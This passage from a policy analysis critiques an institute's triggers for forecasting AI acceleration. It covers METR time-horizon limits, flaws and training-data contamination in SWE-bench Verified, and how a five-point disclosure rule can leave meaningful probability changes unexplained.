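The PDF study also lists documented evidence of AI substantially improving AI. METR's report of 5 November on the acceleration at Anthropic looks like such evidence. On 24 November, the web edition still showed the same probabilities and listed no expert review since August. Because of the publication rule, outsiders can't tell whether the institute had considered the report.

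Another trigger in the PDF study is a METR time horizon (the length of task an AI system completes half the time) of more than 24 hours. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons longer than that. A model could therefore pass 24 hours without anyone being able to show it. The web edition's list doesn't include this trigger.

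The list there includes scores above 90% on three tests at once, one of which is SWE-bench. In February 2026, a month before the web edition's version 1.0, OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had checks that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. In September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed". The appliedAI Institute still calls it the "gold standard" for real-world software engineering.

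About 82 of the 500 problems (16%) are faulty. If their checks rejected every correct solution, a model that made no mistakes would score about 84%. The checks may let some correct solutions through, but a score above 90% could still come as much from remembered answers as from skill. The web edition requires all three scores to be above 90% at the same time, so one broken test can delay the trigger or make it unreliable.

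The five-point rule can leave important changes unexplained. By Bayes' rule, raising acceleration from 45% to 50% requires evidence only 1.2 times as probable under acceleration as under the other scenarios, while raising a plateau from 5% to 10% requires evidence 2.1 times as probable under a plateau. The second change also doubles the expected loss from a plateau for a company that has borrowed money to build data centres. If insurance against a plateau broke even at 8%, it would now be worth buying. Neither change exceeds five points, so the institute wouldn't have to explain either. A series of four-point changes could also go unexplained unless the institute compares each new figure with the last one it explained.

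The institute would do better to explain any change that moves a probability past the break-even point of one of the 33 measures. A change from 41% to 39% might then deserve an announcement even if one from 55% to 65% did not. The institute would first have to estimate what the measures cost.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend triggers, including AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Later in the review, they warn against "trip wires" that would set off a policy automatically. They note that AI systems have passed professional exams and exhausted one benchmark after another, but policy didn't change dramatically in response to any single milestone. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute what they mean once AI has crossed them. The two pieces of advice are compatible if officials must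 reconsider their assumptions when a trigger is met but remain free to choose their response.

Even these triggers would be hard to interpret. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 relies on ratings by its own models, so another laboratory might reach 50% much earlier or much later just by counting differently. Projects lasting several weeks are far beyond what METR's current tasks can measure. Sarma and colleagues suggest following several imperfect indicators at once and checking them much more often than once a year. Anyone who writes a list of triggers could also name a substitute for each test in advance, so that nobody has to choose one after seeing the results.
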